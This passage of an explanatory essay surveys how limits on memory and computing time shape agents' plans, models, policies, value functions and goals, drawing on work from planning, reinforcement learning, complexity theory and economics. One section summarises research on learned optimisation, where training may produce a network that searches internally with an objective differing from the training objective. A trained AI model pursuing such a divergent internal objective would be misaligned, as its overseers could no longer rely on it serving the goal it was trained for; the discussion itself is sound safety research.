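Ginsberg doubted that a useful plan would be much simpler than most. In chess, moving one piece by a single square can change the best move completely. Even in Schoppers's example with the baby, the right response might be to carry both blocks at once or to lock the baby in the bathroom, depending on many details, including whose baby it is. In Ginsberg's test case, a robot must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than $9! = 362{,}880$ situations, and he thought no compact plan could cover them unless the sensors already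 did most of the computation. He accepted that a robot can prepare for every likely contingency, and that approximate plans are good enough for activities such as walking, but he argued that it must be able to stop and think when something unexpected happens.

Ginsberg saw that his count applies equally to planning, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. His only answer was an intuition that people solve such problems by working out what to do, and that machines could do the same. He added that this depends on the environment behaving predictably.

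Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, used the same point against Ginsberg. Ginsberg's count is about arbitrary functions, and would equally prove that vision needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Chapman also objected that Ginsberg's plans had no memory, when even a little memory can make the circuit much smaller.

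Chapman then wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. Blockhead copies any stack of blocks it sees on the right of the scene. It keeps a few visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack, finds another block with the same letter, and puts a second marker on that block. If other blocks are on top of it, Blockhead moves them to the table one at a time. It then adds the block to its copy, moves the first marker up by one, and repeats until it has copied the whole stack. The controlling circuit has 152 gates. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which can be in $45!$ configurations, or about $10^{56}$, and says it acts correctly in all of them.

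Chapman says that Blockhead has no world model and doesn't need one, because almost everything in a model would be irrelevant. When Blockhead digs out a block, for example, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top. However, its 152 gates depend on a separate visual system that finds blocks by letter and reads the simulator's data directly instead of processing an image. The markers are also a form of memory, but they record only a few relevant positions, and Blockhead never predicts the result of a move.

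Blockhead is an awkward case for the compression view. It can copy any stack, so a table would need an entry for each of an enormous number of goals. Blockhead stores a procedure instead of a table or a model, and one procedure is enough because every goal has the same form. The bets on 2,000 unrelated transitions have no common solution, so any program that gets them right must contain information about each transition. A storage limit forces an agent to exploit patterns in the right answers, but these patterns don't have to be the environment's transition function.

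Schoppers (1989, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*) defended his plans as a way to save time by using more storage, and said he found both extremes undesirable. Ginsberg (1989, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*) distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. With the second kind, the robot still needs a planner to produce the results it stores.

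None of them proved how large a plan for a structured problem has to be. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) studied universal plans, which must reach the goal whenever it is reachable. It proved that some planning problems have no universal plan whose size and time per decision both grow at most polynomially with the problem's description, unless the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, collapses to its second level. Most computer scientists believe it doesn't.

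The proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. The initial state encodes a formula with clauses such as "A or B or not C". One kind of action permanently sets a variable to true or false, and another marks a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has the right value. The goal is to satisfy every clause. No solution takes more than $8n^3 + 2n$ actions for $n$ variables. If a small, fast universal plan existed for these problems, we could test whether a formula has a solution by following the plan and seeing whether it reaches the goal. That would give small circuits for every problem in NP, which would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

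A universal plan is easy to construct if either storage or time is unlimited. With unlimited storage, the robot can use a decision tree that checks each fact about the current state once and then gives an action. With unlimited time, it can use an ordinary planner to find a shortest solution from the current state, take the first step and plan again. If the solutions weren't the shortest, the robot might keep doing and undoing the same step. The planner's code is the same for every problem, so only the description of the actions and the goal has to grow. A model and a planner can therefore do everything the decision tree does if storage is the only scarce resource.

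Blockhead is consistent with these results because its problem is easier. It only has to finish the stack, not necessarily in the fewest moves. Jonsson and Backstrom cite a proof by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, some goals in a world of blocks have no small, fast plan that always uses the fewest moves.

### Simple dynamics, hard values

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares the size of a model with the size of a *value function*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally. Many learning methods store a value function instead of a model and choose the action that leads to the highest value. The paper measures size using circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, whose gates can have any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the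 number of bits in the state, but the circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay fixed, as if the agent had a fixed amount of time and could do many calculations in parallel.

In their simplest environment, the state is a string of $n$ bits. An action names two positions, $i$ and $j$, and flips the bits there. Naming the same position twice leaves everything unchanged. The episode lasts $n$ steps, and the agent gets a point for each step on which every bit is 0. The new value of bit $k$ is

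$$s'_k = s_k \oplus [i=k] \oplus [j=k],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. A small circuit of fixed depth can calculate this for all the bits at once.

The value function is much harder to compute. Each action adds two 1s, removes two, or leaves their number the same, so the agent can reach all zeros only from a state with an even number of 1s. From 110110, it needs two actions and then scores a point on each of the four remaining steps, but from 110100 it never scores. In general, a state with $m$ ones has value $n - m/2$ if $m$ is even and 0 if $m$ is odd. Any circuit that computes the value can therefore be used to tell whether $m$ is even, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute this.

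Zhu and colleagues use this gap to explain why methods that learn a model often need less data than methods that learn values. But it doesn't follow that the best policy is hard to represent. Here is a rule for the same environment:

- If there are at least two 1s, flip any two of them.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

No action can remove more than two 1s, so when $m$ is even this rule reaches all zeros as fast as possible and then stays there. When $m$ is odd, every action is equally useless, so the rule is still optimal. The rule therefore works without determining whether $m$ is even or odd. If it always picks the first two 1s, a small circuit of fixed depth can carry it out. Position $k$ holds the first 1 if bit $k$ is 1 and all earlier bits are 0. It holds the second 1 if bit $k$ is 1 and exactly one earlier bit is 1, which the circuit can check by testing each candidate for that earlier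 position in parallel. An agent with only this task doesn't need the value function or the model.

The same is true of the simplest version of their broader family of environments, the *majority* environments. At each step, the agent either flips the current bit in a string or moves a pointer to the next bit in a fixed order. It scores when the string matches a target and the pointer has reached the end. The value depends on how many bits still differ from the target, and small circuits of fixed depth can't compute that count. But the agent only has to flip the current bit if it is wrong and otherwise move on.

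### Hard policies

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) note that the gap in the majority environments may not matter for neural networks, because a network with a fixed number of layers can count bits. They construct environments in which the model is still easy to represent but the best policy is very hard to represent.

In one of these, the state contains a logical formula with $n$ variables and $n$ clauses of three terms each. The agent can give up on its first move for half a point. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time, and gets a full point if the formula comes out true and nothing if it doesn't. A small circuit of fixed depth can record each setting and check every clause. But the agent should give up only if no setting of the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete,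 so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Under standard assumptions, no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the best policy.

In another environment, the state contains a logic circuit whose gates have not yet been evaluated. Each action evaluates one gate, if its inputs are known, and the agent gets a point if the output gate is 1. The best policy is to keep evaluating gates whose inputs are known. Computing the value function at the start, however, requires predicting the final output. This problem is P-complete, so parallel computation probably can't speed it up much. The agent avoids the prediction by letting the environment do the calculation, much as Brooks suggested when he called the world its own best model.

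From these cases, Feng and Zhong propose that the model may be the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. They tested this ordering on four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, by training an agent on each and fitting small networks to its data. In every test, the error was largest for the value function, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the dynamics and rewards. Zhu and colleagues had found the same gap between values and dynamics on five simulated bodies. The policies and values in Feng and Zhong's tests came from trained agents, so they only approximate the optimal ones. The dynamics may also look easy partly because a simulated body moves very little between time steps, so a network can predict most of the next state by copying the current one.

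In the formula environment, the right first move for any particular formula is a single bit, and the difficulty is finding it. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) showed that some environments with short descriptions almost certainly have no good policy short enough to write down, whether or not anyone could find it. The paper contrasts this with colouring a map in three colours so that no neighbours match, where a solution can be very hard to find but is short enough to write down.

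Each environment is a conversation in which the agent tries to convince an examiner that a claim is true. The state is the examiner's entire memory, which initially contains the claim. The examiner flips coins to choose its questions, and the agent answers one bit at a time. The agent scores only if the examiner accepts the claim. The examiner follows a short program, so the environment has a compact description in which each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the current one.

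The claims can come from any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Earlier work had shown that all these problems have a suitable examiner. If the claim is true, a perfect player can always convince the examiner, and if it's false, no player has more than a tiny chance of doing so. If a circuit of polynomial size played well for every claim of a given length, anyone could test a claim by running the conversation many times with that circuit as the player and seeing whether the examiner ever accepts. A circuit of polynomial size could also do this test, so every problem in PSPACE would have polynomial-size circuits, which few computer scientists believe.

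The argument still works if the player convinces the examiner only occasionally. Allender and colleagues therefore prove that for any polynomial $p(n)$, no policy of polynomial size always earns even a fraction $1/p(n)$ of the best possible reward. A policy that small can have a regret close to 1 in these environments. A program that stored the examiner's rules could still play perfectly with a modest amount of memory by checking every possible continuation of the conversation one at a time, but the number of continuations grows exponentially. This is an extreme case of the compression view, since a small program can behave well only by using the model.

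### When a short model doesn't help

A short model is useful only to an agent with enough time to compute with it, as the chess program on the small computer showed. In the formula environment, 30 variables can be set in about a billion ways, and a machine that checks a million per second needs about 18 minutes to try them all. With 60 variables, it needs about 37,000 years. A table can't replace this computation, because even with 30 variables it would need an entry for each of about $10^{160}$ different formulas.

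An agent that has to move within a second could give up every time. This earns half a point, so its regret is one half when the formula has a solution and zero when it doesn't. Better strategies may exist, because the hardness results are about the worst case. Jonsson and Backstrom mention a randomised method called GSAT that performed well on such formulas in practice. An agent that runs a method like this uses the rules to check candidate solutions, but has no guarantee of finding one.

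The ordering of model, policy and value can also be reversed. Suppose a robot uses a machine with a 20-bit display and two buttons. Each minute, the number on the display changes according to an arbitrary fixed table, whatever the robot does. The red button pays the number shown and the green button pays twice as much, so the best policy is always to press green. But the robot needs the table to predict its future earnings, and the table has about a million rows of 20 bits each, or 21 million bits. The value function is therefore as complicated as the dynamics, and even a model that only preserves values has to include the table.

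If the robot also had to bet on what the display will show in ten minutes, it would need a model of the table. But most such tables can't be compressed much below 21 million bits, so a robot with less memory than that couldn't store the model. A limit on storage favours a compact model only if the environment is regular enough to have one.

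## Scarce memory against scarce time: what each limit does to search and goals

Supporters of heuristics are usually concerned with a shortage of time. Brooks objected that a robot that stops to describe a room may act too late, and Schoppers gave his robots stored plans so they wouldn't have to stop and think. The argument for compact models is based on a shortage of memory. The two views might therefore be compatible, because scarce memory would favour a short general procedure and scarce time would favour stored results. This holds for many problems, but there are exceptions in both cases.

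### Exchanging stored bits for steps

In the chess endgame of king and rook against king, there are at most $64^3$ ways to place the three pieces, and either side may be to move, so there are at most 524,288 positions. A table that uses one byte per position to record how many moves the win takes fills half a megabyte. A program with this table chooses a move by looking up the positions it can reach in one move, at most 22 of them. A program that contains only the rules is much smaller, but it may have to look 16 moves ahead to find the mate.

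The 8-megabyte computer described earlier has room for this table. Adding a fourth piece multiplies the table's size by 64, to 32 megabytes, so it no longer fits and the computer has to search. It can still stop searching wherever a capture leads to a position in the three-piece table. The best program for this machine may well combine search with table lookup.

Sunehag defines two quantities that describe this trade. The *computational depth* of an output is the least work needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. The rules of chess determine every entry in the endgame table, so the table has a short description, but it is deep because working out the entries takes a lot of computation. A random string of the same length has no short description, but it is shallow because a program that stores the string can print it without any search. *Work-bounded complexity*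 is the number of bits of extra information a system needs to reach a result within a fixed work budget.

Suppose the lab door has a keypad with a 20-bit code, and the robot tries codes in order. If the right code comes last, this takes about a million tries. Each bit of the code that the robot gets as a hint halves the number. In general, for a code of $n$ bits and a budget of $w$ tries, the work-bounded complexity is

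$$K(w) = n - \lfloor \log_2 w \rfloor.$$

The robot needs to store 10 bits of the door's 20-bit code if it has 1,024 tries, and all 20 if it has only one. The description "the code that opens this door" is equally short however many tries the robot has. This tradeoff between memory and tries holds only for trying codes in order, and a cleverer method might need fewer steps.

A program can also save time by storing results as it runs. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells, where each cell's next state depends on its own state and its eight neighbours. A simple program updates every cell at every step. Hashlife, an algorithm by Bill Gosper, stores each square block it has processed along with the later state of the block's centre, and reuses that result whenever the block recurs. The program is short, but its stored results can fill a large working memory, and they save time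 only on patterns that repeat.

Saving time doesn't always take more space. Sunehag gives the example of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where every cell's new value is the exclusive or of its own value and that of its right-hand neighbour. After two steps, the neighbour has entered the calculation twice and cancelled out, which leaves the original cell and the one two places along. Doubling repeatedly gives

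$$a_i(2^n) = a_i(0) \oplus a_{i+2^n}(0).$$

To find one cell after 1,024 steps, a step-by-step simulation makes 524,800 updates. A program that uses the formula only finds and combines two of the starting values, and its length doesn't depend on the number of steps. Discovering the formula may take much more work than using it.

Scarce memory doesn't always favour a general procedure either. The robot that had to judge a door with three memory states had unlimited time, but its best rule was still crude. It lacked working memory, whereas the argument for compact models is mostly about description length. A short search program can still need a lot of working memory to keep track of the options it has tried.

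### A model longer than the rules of the world

A shortage of time can also change which model is worth having. In the Game of Life, patterns called gliders keep their shape as they travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited time needs only the update rule, because it can simulate every cell. An observer with limited time can predict better by learning what kinds of object appear and how they move. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, conclude that a limited observer can extract more structure from data than the generating program contains.

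They measure this structure by asking which program gives the shortest total description of the data. For a time limit $T$, let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can assign a probability to the data $X$, and generate samples of it, within $T$ steps. The best of them is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \bigl\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\bigr\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. *Epiplexity* is the length of $P^*$, and *time-bounded entropy* is the second term, which measures what still looks random to this observer.

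The following figures are invented to show how epiplexity can depend on time.

| Program | Length | Bits left to specify | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | 100 | 300 | 400 | Long |
| Model of moving objects | 500 | 600 | 1,100 | Moderate |
| Crude statistics | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | Short |

An observer with plenty of time uses the simulation, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With less time, the object model is best and the epiplexity rises to 500 bits. With very little time, only the crude statistics are feasible and the epiplexity falls to 200 bits. The best model is therefore longest when the time limit is moderate.

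Finzi and colleagues tested their measure, epiplexity, on rows of 64 cells that follow simple update rules, each specified by eight bits. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps and estimated epiplexity from how the models' errors fell during training. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the models learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produces partly predictable patterns, and the models kept improving with more computation, so epiplexity was high. Even in a world whose rules take only eight bits to specify, a limited observer may therefore need a simple model or a complicated one, or may find nothing it can learn.

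Predicting data can also require steps that generating it did not. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader trying to predict the name has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues hid part of the input to rule 30, so that a model had to infer the missing bits. The work this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, but hiding a few increased the structure that the models learned. Chess records were also harder for models to predict when the final position came before the moves, but the models learned more structure from them. With little computation, the two orders gave the same results.

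The theorems support much less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator, though produced by a short program, looks almost completely random to any polynomial-time observer and contains almost no structure that such an observer can learn. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data exists whose epiplexity grows with its length, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic. They expect epiplexity usually to increase with computing power, and treat emergent objects like those in the Game of Life as an exception.

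If an agent lacks the time to simulate its world, its best model may be a collection of regularities that is longer than the laws that produce them. The claim that limits force compact models can therefore be misleading. But epiplexity measures the information useful for predicting all of the data, and an agent that only has to choose good actions might be able to ignore most of that information.

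### Does limited compute favour a learned search?

Training can also put ready-made responses into a network or produce a network that searches for its own, although nobody deliberately chooses between the two. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly within it. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that is an optimiser, the network's objective may differ from the one used in training.

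Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that penalising a program's length favours learned optimisers, while penalising its running time disfavours them. Suppose the correct route through a maze has 10,000 junctions, with two ways to go at each. Storing the route takes 10,000 bits. A general maze-solving program might take only 2,000, so a training process that strongly favours short programs would select it, even if it trained only on this maze. But the maze-solving program may explore many dead ends before it outputs a route, while the stored route is available immediately.

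They also give a simple model of how variety in the task matters. Optimisation power is measured in bits, where one bit means halving the set of candidates. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of optimisation when it runs costs $f(x)$ of this budget. Training divides the rest equally among the situations, so the best $x$ is

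$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, let $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two situations, training should build in one bit of search, which gives 50.5 bits per situation instead of 50. With ten, it should build in 5 bits of search, which gives 12.5 instead of 10. With twenty, it should spend the whole budget on search, which gives 10 instead of 5.

This calculation leaves out the time the search takes when the network runs. If the network can only test candidates one by one, 10 bits of search means testing 1,024 of them. A network with time for four candidates is limited to 2 bits, and its best total for twenty situations is $96/20 + 2 = 6.8$. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that computing power puts some upper limit on $x$. The model also assumes that the situations have no responses in common. Blockhead, which copied any stack of blocks with one fixed routine,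 shows that widely varied tasks may need neither search nor a separate answer for each.

The argument about length is less convincing for networks than for ordinary programs. A program can repeat a step a thousand times with a short loop, but a circuit has no loops and needs separate gates for every repetition. This may be why Hubinger and colleagues offer the "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser. A network with a fixed number of separate layers is like a circuit here, so a shortage of parameters may not make it more likely to learn search. A network that reuses its layers, or carries information from one step to the next, is closer to a program with a loop. Hubinger and colleagues expect the ability to store intermediate results to make learned optimisers more likely, because it gives a network more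 time to finish its computation.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects to the argument on similar grounds. Gradient descent trains a network whose size and computation per output are already fixed. A search for a policy may have a shorter description than the policy itself, but the search uses computation and memory that could have run a better policy. Vendrov holds that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this, and suggests that training might produce a diffuse collection of heuristics instead.

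A critic replied, in a comment titled *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, that researchers could build search steps into a network if this made it more capable. Vendrov accepted this and agreed that search is a matter of degree, ranging from a program that lists actions and evaluates their consequences to a thermostat. Vendrov claims that gradient descent pushes networks towards the thermostat end of this range.

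Both sides agree on what each kind of pressure does. Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks of the time would be bundles of heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. The two sides disagree about how strong the pressures are and how much training can precompute. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network might have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Sunehag cites a network that plays strongly without an external search after being trained on a chess engine's evaluations, so much of its skill comes from the engine's earlier search. Finding out whether such a network also plans internally requires looking inside it.

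Vendrov's argument applies most directly to a network that must answer in a single pass. Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and Sunehag describes controller programs that ask a model for an answer, test it, and try again if it fails. These systems have much more time per decision than a single pass allows, and some of them search explicitly, even if the network inside contains no search.

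### Which programs suit which limits

The table shows which kind of program each combination favours, and how well this is established. Storage means space for the program and its data.

| Storage | Time per decision | Tasks | Favoured program | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | Scarce | Known in advance | Table | Proved |
| Scarce | Ample | Few | Any short rule that works | No general result |
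| Scarce | Ample | Many, in a regular environment | Model with search | Proved for some families of tasks |
| Scarce | Scarce | Few | Heuristic | Proved in small examples |
| Scarce | Scarce | Many | Partial model, heuristics and some stored answers | Conjecture |

A large enough table can reproduce any policy, so no other design can outperform it when storage is unlimited and someone else has already computed the answers. If both storage and time are ample, a table and a search can perform equally well.

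Two earlier results support using a world model with search. A program that bets correctly on every transition must be about as long as a description of the environment, though it doesn't need to search. Jonsson and Backstrom's planning problems almost certainly have no universal plan that is both small and fast. Neither result applies to tasks that one simple routine can handle.

Nobody has shown in general what the best program contains when a machine has many tasks and is short of both storage and time. Mixtures of search and stored answers, such as the chess program with a small endgame table, are plausible, but for the hardest problems every program that fits within the limits may do badly. Gradient descent or evolution also has to build any table that an agent stores, and the definition of a bounded optimum leaves out that work.

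### Why evolution might install a goal

Unlike a table, a search needs some standard for comparing results. Economists have asked why evolution would give an animal a utility function when it could fix the animal's responses directly. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies a *bandit problem*, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with random payoffs without knowing how likely each payoff is. A utility function based on the expected number of offspring, combined with a simple rule of thumb, lets the individual adapt quickly to any set of payoff distributions and is evolutionarily optimal.

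This can be better than a list of responses because the list can become very long. Suppose an animal chooses between two bushes. Each bush yields one of ten foods per visit, and the probability of each food is a multiple of one tenth. There are 92,378 possible kinds of bush and about 4.3 billion pairs of different kinds. A list would need a response for every pair, and the animal would have to recognise which kinds it was facing. An animal that stores ten numbers, one for the value of each food, can instead try both bushes and return to the one that gives better results.

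Robson's rule of thumb involves no beliefs about probabilities, so the animal has a goal and learns from experience without storing a model of how likely each result is. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule optimal for all distributions must behave as if it had this same utility function. The converse describes only choices, so an animal could satisfy it without storing any utilities. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson's evolutionary scenarios leave out important ideas from other work on evolution, and that including them gives a different picture of human behaviour.

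Even if evolution produces a utility function, it is not obvious why people should care about food or sex for their own sake when only descendants count for fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, describe one answer from Robson, that offspring are too rare to learn from. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time. An animal eats every day, but it would have very few results to go on if it judged its diet only by its number of descendants. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add that a taste for food combines information from two sources. Evolution's long record shows that food is good, and the individual knows where to find it.

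### When the wrong goal works better

Samuelson and Swinkels explain intermediate goals by limits on how people process information. In their model, an animal may accept or reject an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. It sees a signal about each probability, $s_p$ and $s_q$, and must use the same rule $\varphi$ to turn either signal into an estimate. Reproducing gives it a utility of 1, and the act of eating gives it a further utility $y$, so it eats if

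$$y + \varphi(s_p) > \varphi(s_q).$$

They prove that evolution should set $y$ so that the animal is indifferent exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If the animal already judges these close cases correctly, $y$ should be zero.

In one example, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the animal sees it exactly. The other probability, $q$, is always 1/3, but the signal about it is random noise between 0 and 1. An animal that used a different rule for each signal would ignore the noise, eat whenever $p$ is above 1/3, and reproduce 55.6 per cent of the time. With one rule for both signals and no taste for food, it reproduces 50 per cent of the time. The best taste for food is $y = 1/3$, which raises this to 52.5 per cent. Without a taste for food, switching to another increasing rule $\varphi$ would not help, because the animal would still eat exactly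 when $s_p$ is larger than $s_q$.

The goal therefore corrects an error in the animal's reasoning, and the best correction can change with the situation. Suppose the animal sometimes has to hunt for its food, and the true chance of success after a hunt is only two thirds of what its signal indicates. Its two errors then cancel out in close calls, and the best $y$ is zero. If the food is already in front of it, the best $y$ is still 1/3. Evolution can produce both corrections by giving no reward for eating and a penalty of 1/3 for leaving food that is in sight. Samuelson and Swinkels use such a preference to explain why people find it easier to leave cashews in the pantry than on the table. They prove that a utility function of this form is optimal unless the animal's errors in close calls require the same correction in both situations.

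The main limit in this model is how much knowledge evolution can build into a brain. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a summary of what we know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and might still be a worse guide than our tastes. A taste stores the result of a long process of trial and error in a short form, so the animal doesn't have to store the facts about nutrition or reason from them.

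*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, also treats evolution as selecting agents' rewards. Three of them, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), tested the idea on artificial agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, with a designer in place of evolution. They separated the designer's reward, which measures success, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. For each agent, they searched by simulation for the internal reward that led to the highest score on the designer's reward.

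Their first experiment limited planning time. A simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer's reward counted the worms it ate. The bird could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, all its actions looked equally good and it moved at random. The alternative reward also gave it points for actions it hadn't recently taken in its current location, which made it explore systematically. This helped considerably at planning depths between zero and eight, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. At depth zero the bird acted at random whatever its reward, and at eight or more it already did as well as possible with the designer's reward.

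The second experiment limited what the bird could represent. The bird could plan arbitrarily far ahead, but it couldn't see the worm from a distance or remember where it had already looked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks a full belief state | 115.3 |

The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.15 to eating and 0.99 to trying actions the bird hadn't taken recently. With this reward, the bird got about two thirds as many worms as the agent with a full belief state, although the bird's model couldn't predict where the worms were.

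A third experiment put a dark room in the bird's path, where it couldn't tell two locations apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept going in and out of the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised actions whose results the bird predicted badly, so the bird took the long way round and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 13.8. The highest score Sorg and colleagues found was 90.3. The same reward, without adjustment, more than doubled the bird's score in a different environment where a fan blocked the short route.

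These experiments used small environments, several of which the researchers designed to expose a particular limit. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that changing the goal helps in many environments and for many kinds of limit. They also expect the benefit to disappear as the limits do, because an unbounded agent can maximise the designer's reward directly. A goal that suits a limited agent may therefore become a handicap when the agent gets a faster processor. For example, a bird that could plan all the way to the worm would gain nothing from a reward for trying something new. In a later paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), the same researchers developed a method that uses an agent's own experience to adjust its internal reward during its lifetime.

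## Whether a compute-limited optimum has coherent preferences

The simulated bird with a taste for novelty still maximised the expected value of something, though not what its designer wanted. Some limited agents may do better by making choices that no utility function explains. One known reason is that maximising expected utility can take too long when an agent has many decisions to make. The other is that noise in the decision process can make it worthwhile to distort the evidence.

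### Many decisions at once

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies someone who makes many decisions together, such as a shopper filling a basket or an investor trading dozens of assets. The outcome is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one for each decision. Outcomes are uncertain, so each option is a lottery, and a *menu* is a finite list of lotteries to choose from. In a *product menu*, each decision has its own short list of options, and the person can choose any combination.

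Suppose a delivery robot is packing for its next shift. It has 30 compartments, each of which holds one of two tools. The robot will get one job, drawn at random from a list. Either of two tools works for each job, and the two go in different compartments. The robot scores 1 if it has packed at least one tool that works, and 0 otherwise. The menu only needs to list 60 tools, but the robot can pack more than a billion different kits.

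A choice rule picks something from every possible menu. Camara calls a rule *rational* if every choice it makes maximises the expected value of the same continuous utility function, which is what "coherent preferences" means here. A rule is *tractable* if a computer can carry it out in time at most polynomial in the length $n$ of the menu's description. This is a weak requirement, since a rule that takes $n^{100}$ steps meets it. Tractability restricts the rule as a whole, not any single choice, because a program can always memorise the best option for one particular menu.

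A utility function is symmetric if swapping the results of two decisions makes no difference to it. It is *additively separable* if it is a sum with one term for each decision:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, a rational, tractable and symmetric rule must have an additively separable utility function. P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In a 2018 poll, 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

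The robot's utility function is symmetric, but it isn't additively separable, because a second tool that works adds nothing to the first. If the two tools in each compartment are labelled "true" and "false", a kit sets 30 logical variables, and each job is a clause such as "A or not B", which holds if the robot has a tool that works. The robot's chance of success is the share of clauses that hold, so finding the best kit means satisfying as many clauses as possible, a problem called MAX 2-SAT. Garey and colleagues showed in 1976 that no polynomial-time method solves it unless P = NP. For every other symmetric utility function that isn't additively separable, Camara builds menus that turn maximisation into MAX 2-SAT or into the equally hard problem of satisfying as few clauses as possible.

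An agent whose utility function is additively separable can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. A robot choosing between two tools for each of 30 compartments then has to evaluate only 60 tools. But suppose a robot has two compartments, each of which can hold an indoor tool or an outdoor tool, and the job is equally likely to be indoors or outdoors. If the robot chooses for each compartment separately, the two tools look equally good, so it may pack two indoor tools and succeed half the time. It would always succeed if it packed one of each.

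The theorem is just as restrictive for money. An investor who cares only about total income can tractably maximise expected utility only if they are risk-neutral. A risk-averse investor either fails to maximise expected utility on some menus or needs more than polynomial time.

Without symmetry, tractable maximisers have slightly more freedom. Camara gives the example of a consumer who chooses a place to live, a sunscreen and a winter coat. The best sunscreen and the best coat both depend on the place, but not on each other. With ten options for each, the consumer can find the best sunscreen and, separately, the best coat for each place, then compare the ten places. This takes about 200 evaluations instead of 1,000. Tractable maximisation requires these dependencies between decisions to be sparse. The proof of this version assumes a stronger conjecture, the nonuniform exponential time hypothesis,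 under which logical formulas like those above take nearly exponential time to solve, even with some help prepared in advance for each length of formula.

### The choice trilemma

An agent whose real objective is too hard to maximise can maximise an easier utility function, which keeps its choices coherent, or use a method that gets reasonably close to the best result for its real objective. Camara proves that for many objectives it can't do both. Whatever fraction of the best possible result we require, any rule that is both tractable and coherent falls below it on some menu once there are enough decisions. Some tractable rules that violate the expected-utility axioms guarantee at least half of the best possible result on every product menu. Camara's result assumes that no polynomial-time method solves every NP problem, even with a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. If that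 were false, the polynomial hierarchy would partly collapse, which is unlikely. Jonsson and Backstrom's result about plans also assumes that this collapse doesn't happen.

The theorem applies, for example, when the objective is the square root of total income, $\sqrt{x_1 + x_2 + \dots}$. Suppose an investor has 100 investments to make, and one of 102 equally likely events will happen. Each investment comes in two versions. The "own" version of investment $i$ pays 1 in event $i$, and the "shared" version of every investment pays 1 in events 101 and 102.

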